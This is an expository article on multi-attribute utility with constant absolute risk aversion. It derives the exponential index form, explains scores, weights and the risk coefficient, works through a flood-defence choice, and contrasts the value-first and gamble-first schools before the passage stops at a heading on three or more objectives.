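# Multi-attribute utility with constant absolute risk aversion: scales, weights and the risk coefficient

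## The formula and a worked choice

Multi-attribute utility theory is the part of decision analysis that deals with choices involving several concerns and uncertain outcomes. For example, a town choosing a flood defence cares about its cost and how many homes it protects, and a patient choosing a treatment cares about years of life and health during those years. Decision analysts call each concern an attribute or an objective. They look for a single number, the utility, that combines all the objectives and that the chooser can average over the possible outcomes.

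The exponential index form is one of the most economical ways of building that number. Each objective gets a score z between 0 and 1, the scores get weights w that sum to one, and an exponential curve bends the total:

V = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

U = (1 − exp(−γV)) / (1 − exp(−γ))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. V is the index, a weighted total that runs from 0 to 1, and γ (gamma) is the risk coefficient, which is zero for someone indifferent to risk and larger for someone more cautious. Much of the formula's appeal is that an analyst with ten objectives needs ten scoring scales, ten weights and only one more number for risk. The weighted total is widely used on its own in applied decision analysis. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a 1998 study for the US Air Force in which analysts used one with 134 attributes to compare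 43 proposed systems. Analysts add the exponential when the outcomes are uncertain.

### Expected utility

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued for averaging the utilities of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves, using a coin-tossing game whose prize doubles with every toss that prolongs it. The average prize is infinite, yet *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions* (Klimack, 2002) remarks that most people would sell their place in the game for perhaps 5 to 20 ducats. Bernoulli's explanation was that each further ducat adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea a firmer basis by deriving it from rules of consistent choice. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives a version with five rules. The chooser lists the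 possible outcomes of each option with their probabilities and ranks the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in between, the chooser then names a probability p at which having that outcome for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility, so an outcome with a utility of 0.73 is as good as a 73% chance of the best outcome and a 27% chance of the worst. Substituting the equivalent gamble for every outcome reduces each option to a chance of the best against the worst, and the last rule is to take the option with the larger chance of the best. This chance is the option's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility.

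People do not reliably maximize expected utility. In a pair of questions from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a sure $25,000 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $30,000, a 66% chance of $25,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people then prefer a 33% chance of $30,000 to a 34% chance of $25,000. The second question is the first with a 66% chance of $25,000 removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers. The usual reply is that expected utility is a standard for choosing well and need not describe how people behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* draws the same distinction. The psychologist Ward Edwards reported in 1992 that a gathering of leading experts unanimously endorsed the theory as a standard and unanimously agreed that people fail to meet it. What follows assumes this standard.

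### From constant risk aversion to the exponential

The rules leave the shape of the utility curve almost entirely open. To describe the shape, suppose a person has an amount x of something desirable and faces a small gamble around x, with average zero and variance σ². A cautious person would give up some sure amount π, the risk premium, to be rid of the gamble. At the largest acceptable π,

u(x − π) = E[u(x + gamble)],

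where E means the average over the possible outcomes. For a small gamble the left side is close to u(x) − π·u′(x) and the right side is close to u(x) + ½σ²·u″(x), where u′ is the slope of the utility curve and u″ the rate at which the slope changes. Setting the two equal gives

π ≈ ½σ² · r(x), with r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

The premium is half the variance times r, a result John Pratt published in 1964. Kenneth Arrow worked with the same measure at about the same time. Economists call r absolute risk aversion, and Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit Pratt with showing that it measures aversion to risk locally, at a given level of wealth. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes u″ but not the choices the function implies. Dividing by u′ cancels that change, so r stays the same.

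Now suppose that r has the same value γ everywhere. Since u″/u′ is the derivative of ln u′, the condition becomes

d/dx ln u′(x) = −γ.

Integrating once gives ln u′(x) = −γx + constant, or u′(x) = C·exp(−γx) with C positive. Integrating again gives, for any γ other than zero,

u(x) = D − (C/γ)·exp(−γx).

When γ is zero, the slope is constant and u is a straight line. There are no other solutions, so constant absolute risk aversion implies that u is either exponential or a straight line. The constants C and D only fix the scale. Many economists deny that absolute risk aversion stays constant as people become wealthier.

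### Scores and weights

For the flood defence, suppose a board measures its two objectives in millions of dollars and in homes protected. It takes costs from $0 to $100m and protection from 0 to 1,000 homes as the ranges that matter. One formula turns a level of either objective into a score:

z = (level − worst) / (best − worst).

For homes, the worst level is 0 and the best is 1,000, so 500 homes score 0.5. For cost, the worst level is $100m and the best is $0, so a cost of $40m scores (40 − 100)/(0 − 100) = 0.6. The scores have no units, and a higher score is always better.

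These scores are linear, so the first hundred homes count for as much as the last hundred. The board could use curved scores instead. The usual method is to ask for a midvalue, the level at which half the improvement from worst to best has happened, and then to split each half again. Smith and Dyer show how this can go wrong. In their example, a person values a life as quality × √years × a term for consumption, with quality running from 0.2 to 1. Asked for the midpoint of quality, that person would naturally answer 0.6. But turning the product into a sum requires logarithms, so the sum must use the logarithm of quality, which puts the midpoint at √0.2, or about 0.447. An analyst who used 0.6 in a weighted sum could rank the options wrongly. The proper definition of a midvalue refers to how much of some other objective the person would give up for each half of the improvement, which is easy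 to forget when answering.

In the common method for setting weights, which Klimack describes, the decision maker imagines every objective at its worst level and then considers moving one at a time to its best. The least valuable of these improvements gets a weight of one, the others get multiples of it, and each weight is then divided by the total so that they sum to one. The board's weights are 0.5 each, so it regards saving the whole $100m as exactly as good as going from no homes protected to 1,000. The same weights would express a different judgement if the ranges were different.

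Adding the weighted scores also needs a justification, because it rules out some sensible preferences. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more objectives, a suitable sum exists if and only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that how a person trades some of them against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. With only two objectives, the theory requires a further condition. A plain weighted sum of levels fails in Abbas's example, where the extra wealth that would compensate someone for losing a given amount of breathable air depends heavily on how much air is left. A constant exchange rate between cost and homes seems tolerable over ranges a public budget can absorb.

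The board has two schemes to choose from. The safe one costs $50m and protects 500 homes, so it scores 0.5 on both objectives and its index is 0.5. The risky one costs $40m. With probability 0.6 it works as designed and protects all 1,000 homes, and with probability 0.4 it protects only 100. The cost score is 0.6 either way, so the index is

V = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80 if it works,

V = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 if it does not.

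The risky scheme's average is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.62, so a board indifferent to risk would pick it.

### Bending the index

The remaining step applies the exponential to V. The worst conceivable result, with V = 0, should have utility 0, and the best, with V = 1, should have utility 1, so that utilities keep their meaning as chances of the best outcome. Putting u(0) = 0 into the general solution gives D = C/γ, and putting u(1) = 1 gives C/γ = 1/(1 − exp(−γ)). The denominator is nothing more than this second constant:

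U = (1 − exp(−γV)) / (1 − exp(−γ)).

Dropping the denominator would not change any choice when γ is positive. If γ is negative, however, the numerator, 1 − exp(−γV), falls as V rises, so maximising it alone would select the worst available scheme. The denominator is then also negative, and dividing by it restores the correct order. Klimack gives the form in three cases, for positive, negative and zero coefficients, following a theorem that Krzysztofowicz published in 1983.

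The zero case needs separate handling because the fraction becomes 0/0. Expanding the exponentials for small γ gives

U ≈ V + (γ/2)·V·(1 − V),

which shrinks to V itself as γ goes to zero. Someone indifferent to risk just maximises the average of the weighted sum. The expansion also shows how the curve bends. It meets the straight line at both ends and bulges most in the middle, upwards for positive γ and downwards for negative.

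A negative γ describes a risk-seeking person, who would turn down a sure 0.5 for a coin toss between 0 and 1. Practitioners often quote the reciprocal, 1/γ, which they call the risk tolerance. O'Reilly's *Determining the Risk Tolerance*, a book chapter for practitioners, describes the utility curve as "hill-like" when the tolerance is positive, "bowl-like" when it is negative, and straight when it is infinite.

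An analyst can find γ by asking the board what chance p of the ideal result (1,000 homes protected at no cost), with the worst result otherwise ($100m spent and no homes protected), would be exactly as good as the safe scheme for certain. That chance is the safe scheme's utility. At the scheme's value of V = 0.5, the formula simplifies to U = 1/(1 + exp(−γ/2)), so γ = 2·ln(p/(1 − p)). An answer of 50% means γ = 0, and an answer of 73% means γ = 2. According to Klimack, analysts often fit the curve through a single elicited point, which is quick but leaves no other point to check the curve against.

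### The certainty equivalent and the choice

Utilities are awkward to discuss in a meeting, so it helps to convert them back. The certainty equivalent of a gamble, CE, is the sure index value with the same utility as the gamble. Setting U(CE) equal to the expected utility, the denominator cancels and leaves

exp(−γ·CE) = E[exp(−γV)],

CE = −(1/γ)·ln E[exp(−γV)].

With γ = 2, the average of exp(−2V) for the risky scheme is 0.6 × exp(−1.6) + 0.4 × exp(−0.7) = 0.1211 + 0.1986 = 0.3198. Its logarithm is −1.140, so the certainty equivalent is 0.570. The safe scheme has no uncertainty, so its certainty equivalent is 0.50. The risky scheme is still better, but its lead has shrunk from 0.12 to 0.07. The expected utilities are 0.787 for the risky scheme and 0.731 for the safe one.

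The 0.05 difference is the risk premium, which can be converted into homes or dollars. With the cost held at $40m, an index of 0.57 corresponds to protecting 540 homes for certain, while the risky scheme protects 640 on average. A board with γ = 2 would accept protecting about 100 fewer homes on average, or pay about $10m, to remove the uncertainty.

To find where the choice switches, set the two certainty equivalents equal:

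0.6·exp(−0.8γ) + 0.4·exp(−0.35γ) = exp(−0.5γ).

Substituting y = exp(0.15γ) gives the cubic 0.4y³ − y² + 0.6 = 0. One root is y = 1, the uninteresting case γ = 0. The other positive root is y = (3 + √33)/4, about 2.186, which gives γ = ln(2.186)/0.15, or about 5.21. The board should take the risky scheme if γ is below this value and the safe one if it is above. The table also gives, for each γ, the chance of success the risky scheme would need to match the safe one.

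| γ | Certainty equivalent of the risky scheme | Better scheme | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.665 | risky | 24% |
| 0 | 0.620 | risky | 33% |
| 2 | 0.570 | risky | 44% |
| 4 | 0.524 | risky | 54% |
| 5.21 | 0.500 | neither | 60% |
| 6 | 0.487 | safe | 64% |
| 10 | 0.440 | safe | 79% |

A γ of 5.2 is cautious, but not absurd for a public body. As a rule of thumb for exponential utility, a person is roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that wins the risk tolerance or loses half of it. At γ = 5.2 the tolerance is 0.19 of the index, so with the cost fixed, the board would be nearly indifferent to a coin toss between protecting about 380 more homes and about 190 fewer. In a gamble between the ideal and the worst result, the same board would want a 93% chance of the ideal before it gave up the safe scheme. A sensible analyst would report that the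 risky scheme is preferable unless the board is this cautious, and would put less trust in any single value of γ.

As γ grows without limit, the certainty equivalent falls towards the worst possible outcome, here 0.35, and as γ goes to minus infinity, it rises towards the best, 0.80. The formula is also used outside decision analysis. For losses, the sign changes and it becomes (1/γ)·ln E[exp(γX)], which risk theorists call the entropic risk measure. Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization*, adapt it as an objective for training quantum circuits and prove the corresponding limits in that setting.

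Because γ is constant, shifting every outcome of a gamble by the same amount shifts its certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. Suppose a new levy adds $10m to the cost of both schemes. Every index value falls by 0.05, so both certainty equivalents fall by 0.05 and the board's choice stays the same whatever its γ. Conveniently, costs common to all the options can be left out of the comparison. Critics of constant risk aversion find this property hard to believe when the shift is large.

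### Normally distributed scores

When the scores are jointly normal the logarithm disappears. The index is then normal as well, with mean μ equal to the weighted sum of the average scores, and the average of exp(−γV) is exp(−γμ + γ²σ²/2). Hence

CE = μ − (γ/2)·σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the whole index. For two objectives,

σ² = w₁²·Var(z₁) + w₂²·Var(z₂) + 2·w₁·w₂·Cov(z₁, z₂).

The deduction is Pratt's half-variance premium, which is exact rather than approximate when the scores are normally distributed. The covariance term makes the deduction larger when good scores on one objective tend to come with good scores on the other, and smaller when they tend to come with poor ones. A normal distribution has no limits, but the scores stop at 0 and 1, so the formula is only approximate for any index of this kind. The approximation is good when the distribution is narrow and lies well inside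 that range.

The risky scheme is a hard test of the normal formula because it has only two possible results, which makes its distribution far from normal. Its index has variance 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.0486. At γ = 2 the formula gives 0.62 − 0.0486 = 0.571, against the exact 0.570. It puts the switch to the safe scheme at γ = 4.9, where the exact answer is 5.2. At γ = 10 it gives 0.377 against 0.440, which is too inaccurate to use. The error grows with γ because the exponential puts more weight on the worst outcome, and the mean and variance carry too little information about that end of the distribution.

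The adjustment for risk is often too small to matter. Kirkwood (2004), in *Approximating Risk Aversion in Decision Analysis Applications*, used simulations of decisions with a single measure of value to derive guidelines for when an analyst needs expected utility and when a plain average is enough. For the flood schemes at γ = 0.5, the risky scheme leads the safe one by 0.12 before the deduction for risk, which is about 0.012.

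## The view that one risk coefficient should act on a single index of value

In the exponential index form, the scores and weights represent the board's preferences among certain outcomes, and γ represents its attitude to risk. Several decision analysts regard this separation as the main reason to use the formula. Ronald Howard and James Matheson, two of the field's founders, have defended some version of this view, as have Abbas, Craig Kirkwood, and James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin. They advise the decision maker to settle the trade-offs between certain outcomes first and then answer one question about risk.

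### Value before risk

Matheson and Howard called the first part of the work the deterministic phase of a decision analysis. The analyst treats every outcome as certain and asks which outcomes are better, and how much of one objective would make up for a loss on another. The answers give each outcome a single number, V. If nothing were uncertain, the board could choose by V alone. Otherwise it also needs utilities, but only for values of V. Abbas notes that a person answering the risk question at this stage need not think about the levels of the separate objectives.

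The first phase is also the time to remove objectives that do not belong. *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* (Abbas and Cadenbach, 2018) proposes asking whether a company that wants profit would accept less of it for a better result on another measure. Market share usually fails this test, because the company cares about it only as a sign of future profit. Reliability, defined as the chance of a breakdown, fails because it is a probability. Probabilities belong in the averaging, and the objectives should describe what happens if the breakdown occurs. The flood board would make the same mistake if it added "chance that the scheme works" as a third objective, since the 60% already enters through the expected utility.

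There is also a practical argument for this view. In a large study, different experts often assess the utilities of different objectives, so the combined function can contain several people's attitudes to risk. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, would ask the experts only how much they value levels that are certain to be achieved, and would take the attitude to risk from whoever is responsible for the decision. A hydrologist might then help to score flood protection without her own caution affecting the choice between schemes.

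### Diminishing value and the chain rule

In an example from Dyer and Sarin, a person is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss between eight oranges and none. The coin toss averages four oranges, so this person is risk-averse by Pratt's measure. But the first three oranges may be worth as much to them as the next five. On a value scale where none scores 0 and eight score 1, three oranges would then score 0.5, exactly the average score of the coin toss. Diminishing value would fully explain the indifference, without any aversion to risk itself. If the same person were instead indifferent between two oranges and the coin toss, the extra caution would be a response to risk.

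Dyer and Sarin call this remaining caution relative risk aversion. Economists use that name for Pratt's measure multiplied by wealth, so Fleisher (1985), in *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk*, renamed Dyer and Sarin's concept intrinsic risk aversion. In the exponential index form, it is γ, the risk aversion on the index.

The relation between γ and risk aversion on a single objective follows from differentiating twice. Write U = u(V), where V depends on the level xᵢ of objective i, and hold the other objectives fixed:

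∂U/∂xᵢ = u′(V) · ∂V/∂xᵢ

∂²U/∂xᵢ² = u″(V) · (∂V/∂xᵢ)² + u′(V) · ∂²V/∂xᵢ²

Dividing the second line by the first and changing the sign gives Pratt's measure for objective i:

rᵢ = γ · ∂V/∂xᵢ + mᵢ, with mᵢ = −(∂²V/∂xᵢ²)/(∂V/∂xᵢ).

Abbas calls this the chain rule for risk aversion. The first term converts units, since γ is an amount per unit of index and ∂V/∂xᵢ is the amount of index that one more unit of the objective adds. The second term, mᵢ, measures how quickly the value of extra units falls, whether or not there is risk.

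With linear scores, one more unit of objective i always adds wᵢ/Rᵢ to the index, where Rᵢ is the range between its worst and best levels. The second term is then zero, which leaves the natural-unit coefficient

aᵢ = γwᵢ/Rᵢ.

For the flood board with γ = 2, the risk coefficient is 2 × 0.5/1,000 = 0.001 per home and 2 × 0.5/100 = 0.01 per million dollars saved. By the half-variance rule, the board would give up about five homes to avoid a coin toss between 100 more homes and 100 fewer.

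If the board instead scored homes by the square root of the fraction protected, the first hundred homes would count for much more than the last hundred. At 500 homes, the first term would be about 0.0007 and the second, which comes from the curvature of the score, would be 0.001. The score would therefore account for more than half of the board's apparent caution about homes. Even with γ = 0, the board would turn down a fair gamble on homes, much like the person with the oranges.

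Constant risk aversion on the index need not mean constant risk aversion on anything the index contains. Abbas adapts an example from Howard in which the value of a life is consumption × healthᵑ, where health runs from 0 to 1 and the power η sets how much health matters. The risk aversion on consumption is then γ × healthᵑ. It rises with health, because a dollar adds more value to a healthy life and a gamble over dollars is therefore a larger gamble over value. Dyer and Sarin work out a case that bears on wealth. If the value of wealth x is −exp(−kx), with k positive, the chain rule gives

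r = k + γk·exp(−kx),

which falls as x rises. So evidence that people take larger gambles as they get richer does not by itself count against a constant γ.

### Which index the exponential should act on

Any increasing transformation of V ranks sure outcomes in the same order, so V² works as well as V for choosing between schemes with known results. But the two give different answers under risk. If a board applied the exponential with γ = 2 to V², its risk aversion on V would be 4V − 1/V, by the chain rule. It would seek risk when V was below 0.5 and avoid risk above that. The assumption that γ is constant therefore has no definite meaning until there is a basis for choosing one index among all those that give the same ranking.

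Dyer and Sarin choose the index that measures strength of preference, so an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 is as big an improvement as one from 0.7 to 0.8. David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued in 1979 that a rational person's risk aversion on such an index should be constant. By the integration in the previous section, utility is then an exponential function of the index. Constant risk aversion is easier to accept for value than for money. A rich person has reason to worry less about losing $10,000 because it matters less to them. That reason doesn't apply to the index, where a loss of 0.1 matters equally from any starting point.

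Weights and scores for sure outcomes do not automatically produce an index that measures strength of preference as well as ranking outcomes. For an additive index to do both, Smith and Dyer list two conditions besides the independence of trade-offs described earlier. First, the preferred of two outcomes must always count as the bigger improvement over any starting point worse than both. Second, the size of an improvement on at least one objective must not depend on the levels of the others. For the flood board, going from 200 protected homes to 300 should be as big an improvement at a cost of $90m as at $10m.

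Many theorists doubt that comparing the strengths of two preferences means anything. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that, if asked for such a comparison, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." No choice, real or hypothetical, corresponds to the answer. Dyer and Sarin considered defining strength of preference through choices between gambles, but this would make value and utility identical and leave no separate attitude to risk to measure. They also considered willingness to pay, but that requires an additive index that includes money. They were left with introspection, which they conceded an observer cannot check against choices.

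In Smith and Dyer's later exchange, Dyer replies that people are quite willing to compare improvements when an analyst asks. This willingness is weak evidence that their answers measure something, so a cautious analyst would look for support from choices. When money is one of the objectives, the board can provide that support by stating how much it would pay for each improvement.

### Sure trade-offs and weights

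For every value of γ, U rises with V. A board with γ = 10 and a board with γ = −2 therefore rank sure outcomes identically, and with the flood weights both regard $1m as worth ten homes. Disagreement about how cautious to be is no reason to change an agreed exchange rate between money and homes.

Methods that begin with a separate utility function for each objective lack this guarantee. Abbas and Cadenbach illustrate the problem with electrical power, which equals the square of the current times the resistance. Suppose a designer cares only about power but assesses one exponential utility for current and another for resistance, and then multiplies them. A current of 2 amps through 1 ohm gives the same power as 1 amp through 4 ohms, so the two designs should have the same utility, which requires the coefficient for current to be three times the coefficient for resistance. But 3 amps through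 1 ohm also matches 1 amp through 9 ohms, and equal utility there requires a ratio of four, so no pair of coefficients satisfies both.

In their other example, a company machines parts and values each part by the time it takes and by the cost and working life of the cutting tool. With γ = 0.01 per dollar, the company would trade a particular sure result for a gamble with a 94.5% chance of the better outcome. The multiplicative form, which builds utility from one function per objective, requires that percentage to stay the same when the tool's life changes. At a tool life of 1.5 hours, the company would then have to treat $615 and $515 as equally good, which conflicts with a value function it has already accepted. The example has less force against someone who has no such function and starts from gambles.

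Under the formula aᵢ = γwᵢ/Rᵢ, a heavier weight on an objective also means more risk aversion on that objective. If the board raises the weight on homes from 0.5 to 0.8 and keeps γ at 2, its coefficient for homes rises from 0.001 to 0.0016. With the cost fixed, the sure number of homes it would accept in place of a coin toss between 1,000 and none falls from 380 to 318. Its coefficient for money drops from 0.01 to 0.004, so it becomes less averse to the risk of cost overruns, although it has said nothing new about risk.

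Defenders of this view argue that when homes count for more, the same gamble on homes puts more of the index at stake, so a board with the same caution about the index should be more reluctant to take it. But a board might reasonably care a great deal about homes and still want to protect as many as possible on average, while being cautious with public money. Linear scores and a single positive γ cannot represent those preferences. Curved scores could, but with γ = 2 and equal weights, the board would be neutral to risk on homes only if the thousandth home added 2.7 times as much value as the first. Few boards would accept that valuation of sure outcomes, and it would change their choices even between schemes with no risk.

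Much therefore depends on Dyer and Sarin's conjecture that a person in a given role has the same risk aversion on value for every objective. They expected risk aversion to differ between roles, for instance between a person's decisions as a company manager and their private investments. Some studies had found a decision maker seeking risk on one objective and avoiding it on another, and Dyer and Sarin suggested that adjusting for diminishing value might remove the difference.

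### Setting the coefficient

If one coefficient is enough, one well-chosen question should reveal it. The most direct question offers a coin toss between the worst possible result, with an index of 0, and the best, with an index of 1. The board names the sure index value c that it would accept instead. Equating expected utilities gives

exp(−γc) = (1 + exp(−γ))/2.

An answer of c = 0.283 means γ = 2. There is no simple formula for γ in terms of c, but a spreadsheet can solve the equation. The last column gives the sure result as a scheme with the same score on both objectives.

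| γ | Sure index value c | A scheme with that value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.717 | 717 homes for $28m |
| 0 | 0.500 | 500 homes for $50m |
| 1 | 0.380 | 380 homes for $62m |
| 2 | 0.283 | 283 homes for $72m |
| 4 | 0.169 | 169 homes for $83m |
| 5.21 | 0.132 | 132 homes for $87m |

The last row shows the point at which the board should switch from the risky scheme to the safe one. To reach it, the board would have to consider protecting 132 homes at a cost of $87m at least as good as an even chance of protecting all 1,000 at no cost. Errors of ordinary size matter little to this decision, because answers between 0.25 and 0.32 put γ between about 1.6 and 2.4, and the risky scheme is better throughout that range.

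No board will face a coin toss between a perfect result and a disaster, so its answer to a question about one may be little more than a guess. Dyer and Sarin suggest asking instead about gambles on whichever objective the decision maker finds easiest. In their example, a person choosing a car can answer questions about gambles on its cost but not on its appearance. The analyst works out the risk aversion on value from the answers about cost, then applies it to the value scale for appearance.

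The flood board could do the same. Suppose that, with the number of homes fixed, it is indifferent between a sure cost of $62m and a coin toss between paying nothing and paying $100m. This implies a coefficient of 0.01 per million dollars, so γ = 0.01 × 100/0.5 = 2. The board could then answer the question about the whole index as a check. An answer of 0.169 would imply γ = 4, so the scores, one of the answers, or the assumption that a single coefficient describes this board would be wrong.

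In his 1997 textbook, *Strategic Decision Making*, Kirkwood calls the reciprocal 1/γ the multiattribute risk tolerance. For the board it is 0.5 of the index. When money is an objective, the same coefficient becomes a dollar risk tolerance,

R/(γw) = 100/(2 × 0.5) = $100m.

In Howard's test, described in the previous section, the board would say whether it would accept a coin toss that wins $100m or loses $50m. For exponential utility, the exact point of indifference is a gain of $96m against a loss of $48m.

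Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports rules of thumb that help in judging whether $100m is reasonable for a company. Howard's interviews with senior executives typically gave a risk tolerance of about a sixth of the book value of the firm's equity, and other consultants recommend a fifth of its market value. By these rules, a tolerance of $100m suits a company with about $600m of book equity or $500m of market value. Smith thinks large companies should accept much more risk than that. A shareholder with a small share of a firm bears only that share of its losses, so they would want the firm to use their own tolerance divided by their share.

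By the same reasoning, if a town's 50,000 households shared the cost of the flood scheme equally, and each had a risk tolerance of $20,000, the town's tolerance would be $1bn and γ would be 0.2. The board would then be almost neutral to risk about homes as well, and would accept 488 homes for certain in place of a coin toss between 1,000 and none. But a flooded household does not share its loss with the others in the way that taxpayers share a cost overrun, so a coefficient that suits the money probably understates how cautious the board should be about the homes.

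### An index in money

The chain rule also gives a direct relation between two objectives. Write it once for objective x and once for objective y, move the m terms to the left, and divide one by the other. The coefficient γ cancels:

(rₓ − mₓ)/(r_y − m_y) = (∂V/∂x)/(∂V/∂y).

The right-hand side is the trade-off rate, the amount of y that compensates for losing one unit of x. Matheson and Abbas called this relation utility transversality in their 2005 paper of that title. For the flood board, the m terms are zero, the two coefficients are 0.01 and 0.001, and their ratio is ten homes per million dollars, the rate the weights had already fixed. Risk aversion on one objective, together with the trade-offs, therefore determines risk aversion on all the others. Matheson went further in his praise for Abbas's *Foundations of Multiattribute Utility*, writing that "there is only one dimension of risk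 attitude."

Since γ cancels, the relation does not depend on the units of the index, and the analyst may as well choose convenient ones. Abbas favours money. At ten homes per million dollars, each home is worth $0.1m, and the board can value any result as

M = 0.1 × homes − cost, in millions of dollars.

The safe scheme is worth 50 − 50 = $0. The risky one is worth 100 − 40 = $60m if it works and 10 − 40 = −$30m if it does not. The index from 0 to 1 covers $200m, so γ = 2 becomes 0.01 per million dollars, which again gives a tolerance of $100m. The certainty equivalent of the risky scheme is $14m. The choice is the same, but "$14m better than the safe scheme" is easier to discuss than 0.570 against 0.500. The dollar tolerance also does not depend on the ranges of the scales. If the board extended its cost scale to $200m without changing its preferences, the weights would change and γ would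 have to rise from 2 to 3, but the tolerance would still be $100m.

An index in money also puts a price on information. Suppose engineers could find out in advance whether the risky scheme would work. The board would then build it if it would work and the safe one if not. This plan gives a 60% chance of $60m and a 40% chance of $0. Its certainty equivalent is $31.6m, compared with $14.0m without the study, so the board should pay up to $17.6m for the study. The subtraction is exact here because risk aversion is constant and every dollar counts the same.

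The assumption that every dollar counts the same is also the weak point of the money index. Smith and Dyer give the example of a doctor choosing between jobs. If she finds $100,000 a year in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year to her. To add such amounts into an index, the analyst must assume that they do not depend on her salary, yet she might well pay more to live in a pleasant city if she earned more. Smith and Dyer add that in the public sector, the people who know about an objective may be far removed from those who pay for it. A flood engineer's opinion of what a protected home is worth in taxpayers' money may not be the right one. Still, the board has to trade money against homes whatever method it uses, and a dollar amount makes that judgement easier to criticise than a weight does.

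Abbas's example of a cash flow over two years shows the method at work when the objectives are both money. Let x be the amount a person receives this year and y the amount next year, with a discount factor β, so that the value is V = x + βy. Applying the exponential gives

U = −exp(−γ(x + βy)) = −exp(−γx) · exp(−γβy).

The coefficient for next year's money is γβ, which is the natural-unit coefficient with β as the weight. If β = 0.9 and the risk tolerance for this year's money is $100m, the tolerance for next year's is about $111m. The person is less averse to gambles on later money because it is worth less today.

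Abbas concludes that one should discount value, not utility. If someone instead discounted the utilities and used −exp(−γx) − β·exp(−γy), again with a tolerance of $100m, they would prefer a sure $50m in each year to a sure $100m now, even though the two payments have a present value of only $95m. At a low enough γ the choice would reverse, so the risk coefficient would determine the choice between two options that involve no risk. Some people may prefer an even income to a larger one that arrives all at once. On Abbas's approach, they should include that preference in V, where it stays the same whatever risk coefficient they choose.

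## The view that the form must be derived from choices between gambles

The approach in the previous section starts from an index of value and brings in risk afterwards. Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa, Robert Pollak, Richard Meyer and Peter Fishburn, who worked out much of the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, started from gambles. They held that a formula needs conditions behind it that the decision maker can check. In the routine Keeney describes in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), the analyst postulates a condition on preferences, derives the formula it implies, checks the condition with the decision maker, and only then asks for numbers. Keeney wanted formulas that were general enough for many real problems and needed only a few questions that a person could reasonably answer.

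This approach avoids the doubt about strength of preference because every answer is a choice, even if hypothetical. It leads to the same family of formulas as the exponential index form.

### Utility independence

Suppose the flood board fixes the cost at $20m and considers a coin toss between protecting 1,000 homes and protecting none. It judges protecting 380 homes for certain to be just as good. The analyst then asks the same question with the cost fixed at $80m. If the answer is still 380, and the board's answer for every other gamble on homes is also the same at every cost, then homes are utility independent of cost. In general, an objective is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed.

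Preferential independence, which the first section used to justify adding scores, concerns trade-offs between sure outcomes, while utility independence concerns gambles. Utility independence can hold in one direction without holding in the other. A board that had already committed $80m might feel it needed something to show for the money, and accept a sure 300 homes instead of the coin toss. Its attitude to gambles on homes would then depend on cost, even if its attitude to gambles on cost were the same at every number of homes.

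In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1971) began with a condition he called risk independence, which is narrower than utility independence. Risk independence requires Pratt's measure of risk aversion for one objective to be the same at every level of the others. Pratt's measure only makes sense for a single quantity with a smooth, increasing utility function. Utility independence doesn't have these requirements, so it can also apply to objectives with separate categories, or to several objectives taken together.

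### The proof for two objectives

Let u(x, y) be the utility of having level x of one objective and level y of the other, with u equal to zero at a base point (x₀, y₀). Let a(x) = u(x, y₀) be the utility of x when y is at its base, and let b(y) = u(x₀, y). Keeney assumes that each objective is utility independent of the other.

Two utility functions express the same preferences over gambles only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Fixing y at a new level may therefore change the multiple and the constant, but nothing else:

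u(x, y) = f(y)·a(x) + g(y).

At x = x₀ the term a(x₀) is zero, so g(y) = b(y). The same argument with the objectives exchanged gives a second expression for the same utility, so

f(y)·a(x) + b(y) = h(x)·b(y) + a(x).

Collecting terms gives

(f(y) − 1)/b(y) = (h(x) − 1)/a(x).

The left side varies only with y and the right side only with x. They can be equal everywhere only if both equal some constant k. Hence f(y) = 1 + k·b(y), and

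u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + k·a(x)·b(y).

An analyst now needs two curves, one for each objective, and two further utilities that put the curves on a common scale and fix k. For the flood board, give the worst result a utility of 0 and the ideal result a utility of 1. Suppose the board finds protecting all 1,000 homes at a cost of $100m exactly as good as a 73.1% chance of the ideal result and a 26.9% chance of the worst, and gives the same answer for spending nothing and protecting no homes. Then 1 = 0.731 + 0.731 + k × 0.731², so k = −0.865. The negative sign means that an improvement in one objective adds less utility when the other is already good.

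Keeney also shows that if the uncertainties about the two objectives are statistically independent, the analyst can replace each uncertain objective by its certainty equivalent and then combine the two. Suppose the risky flood scheme were equally likely to cost $30m or $50m, whether or not it worked. With the coefficients from the previous section, a board with γ = 2 would treat the cost as a sure $40.5m and the protection as a sure 540 homes. If the cost tended to overrun when the scheme failed, this method would give the wrong answer.

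### Three or more objectives

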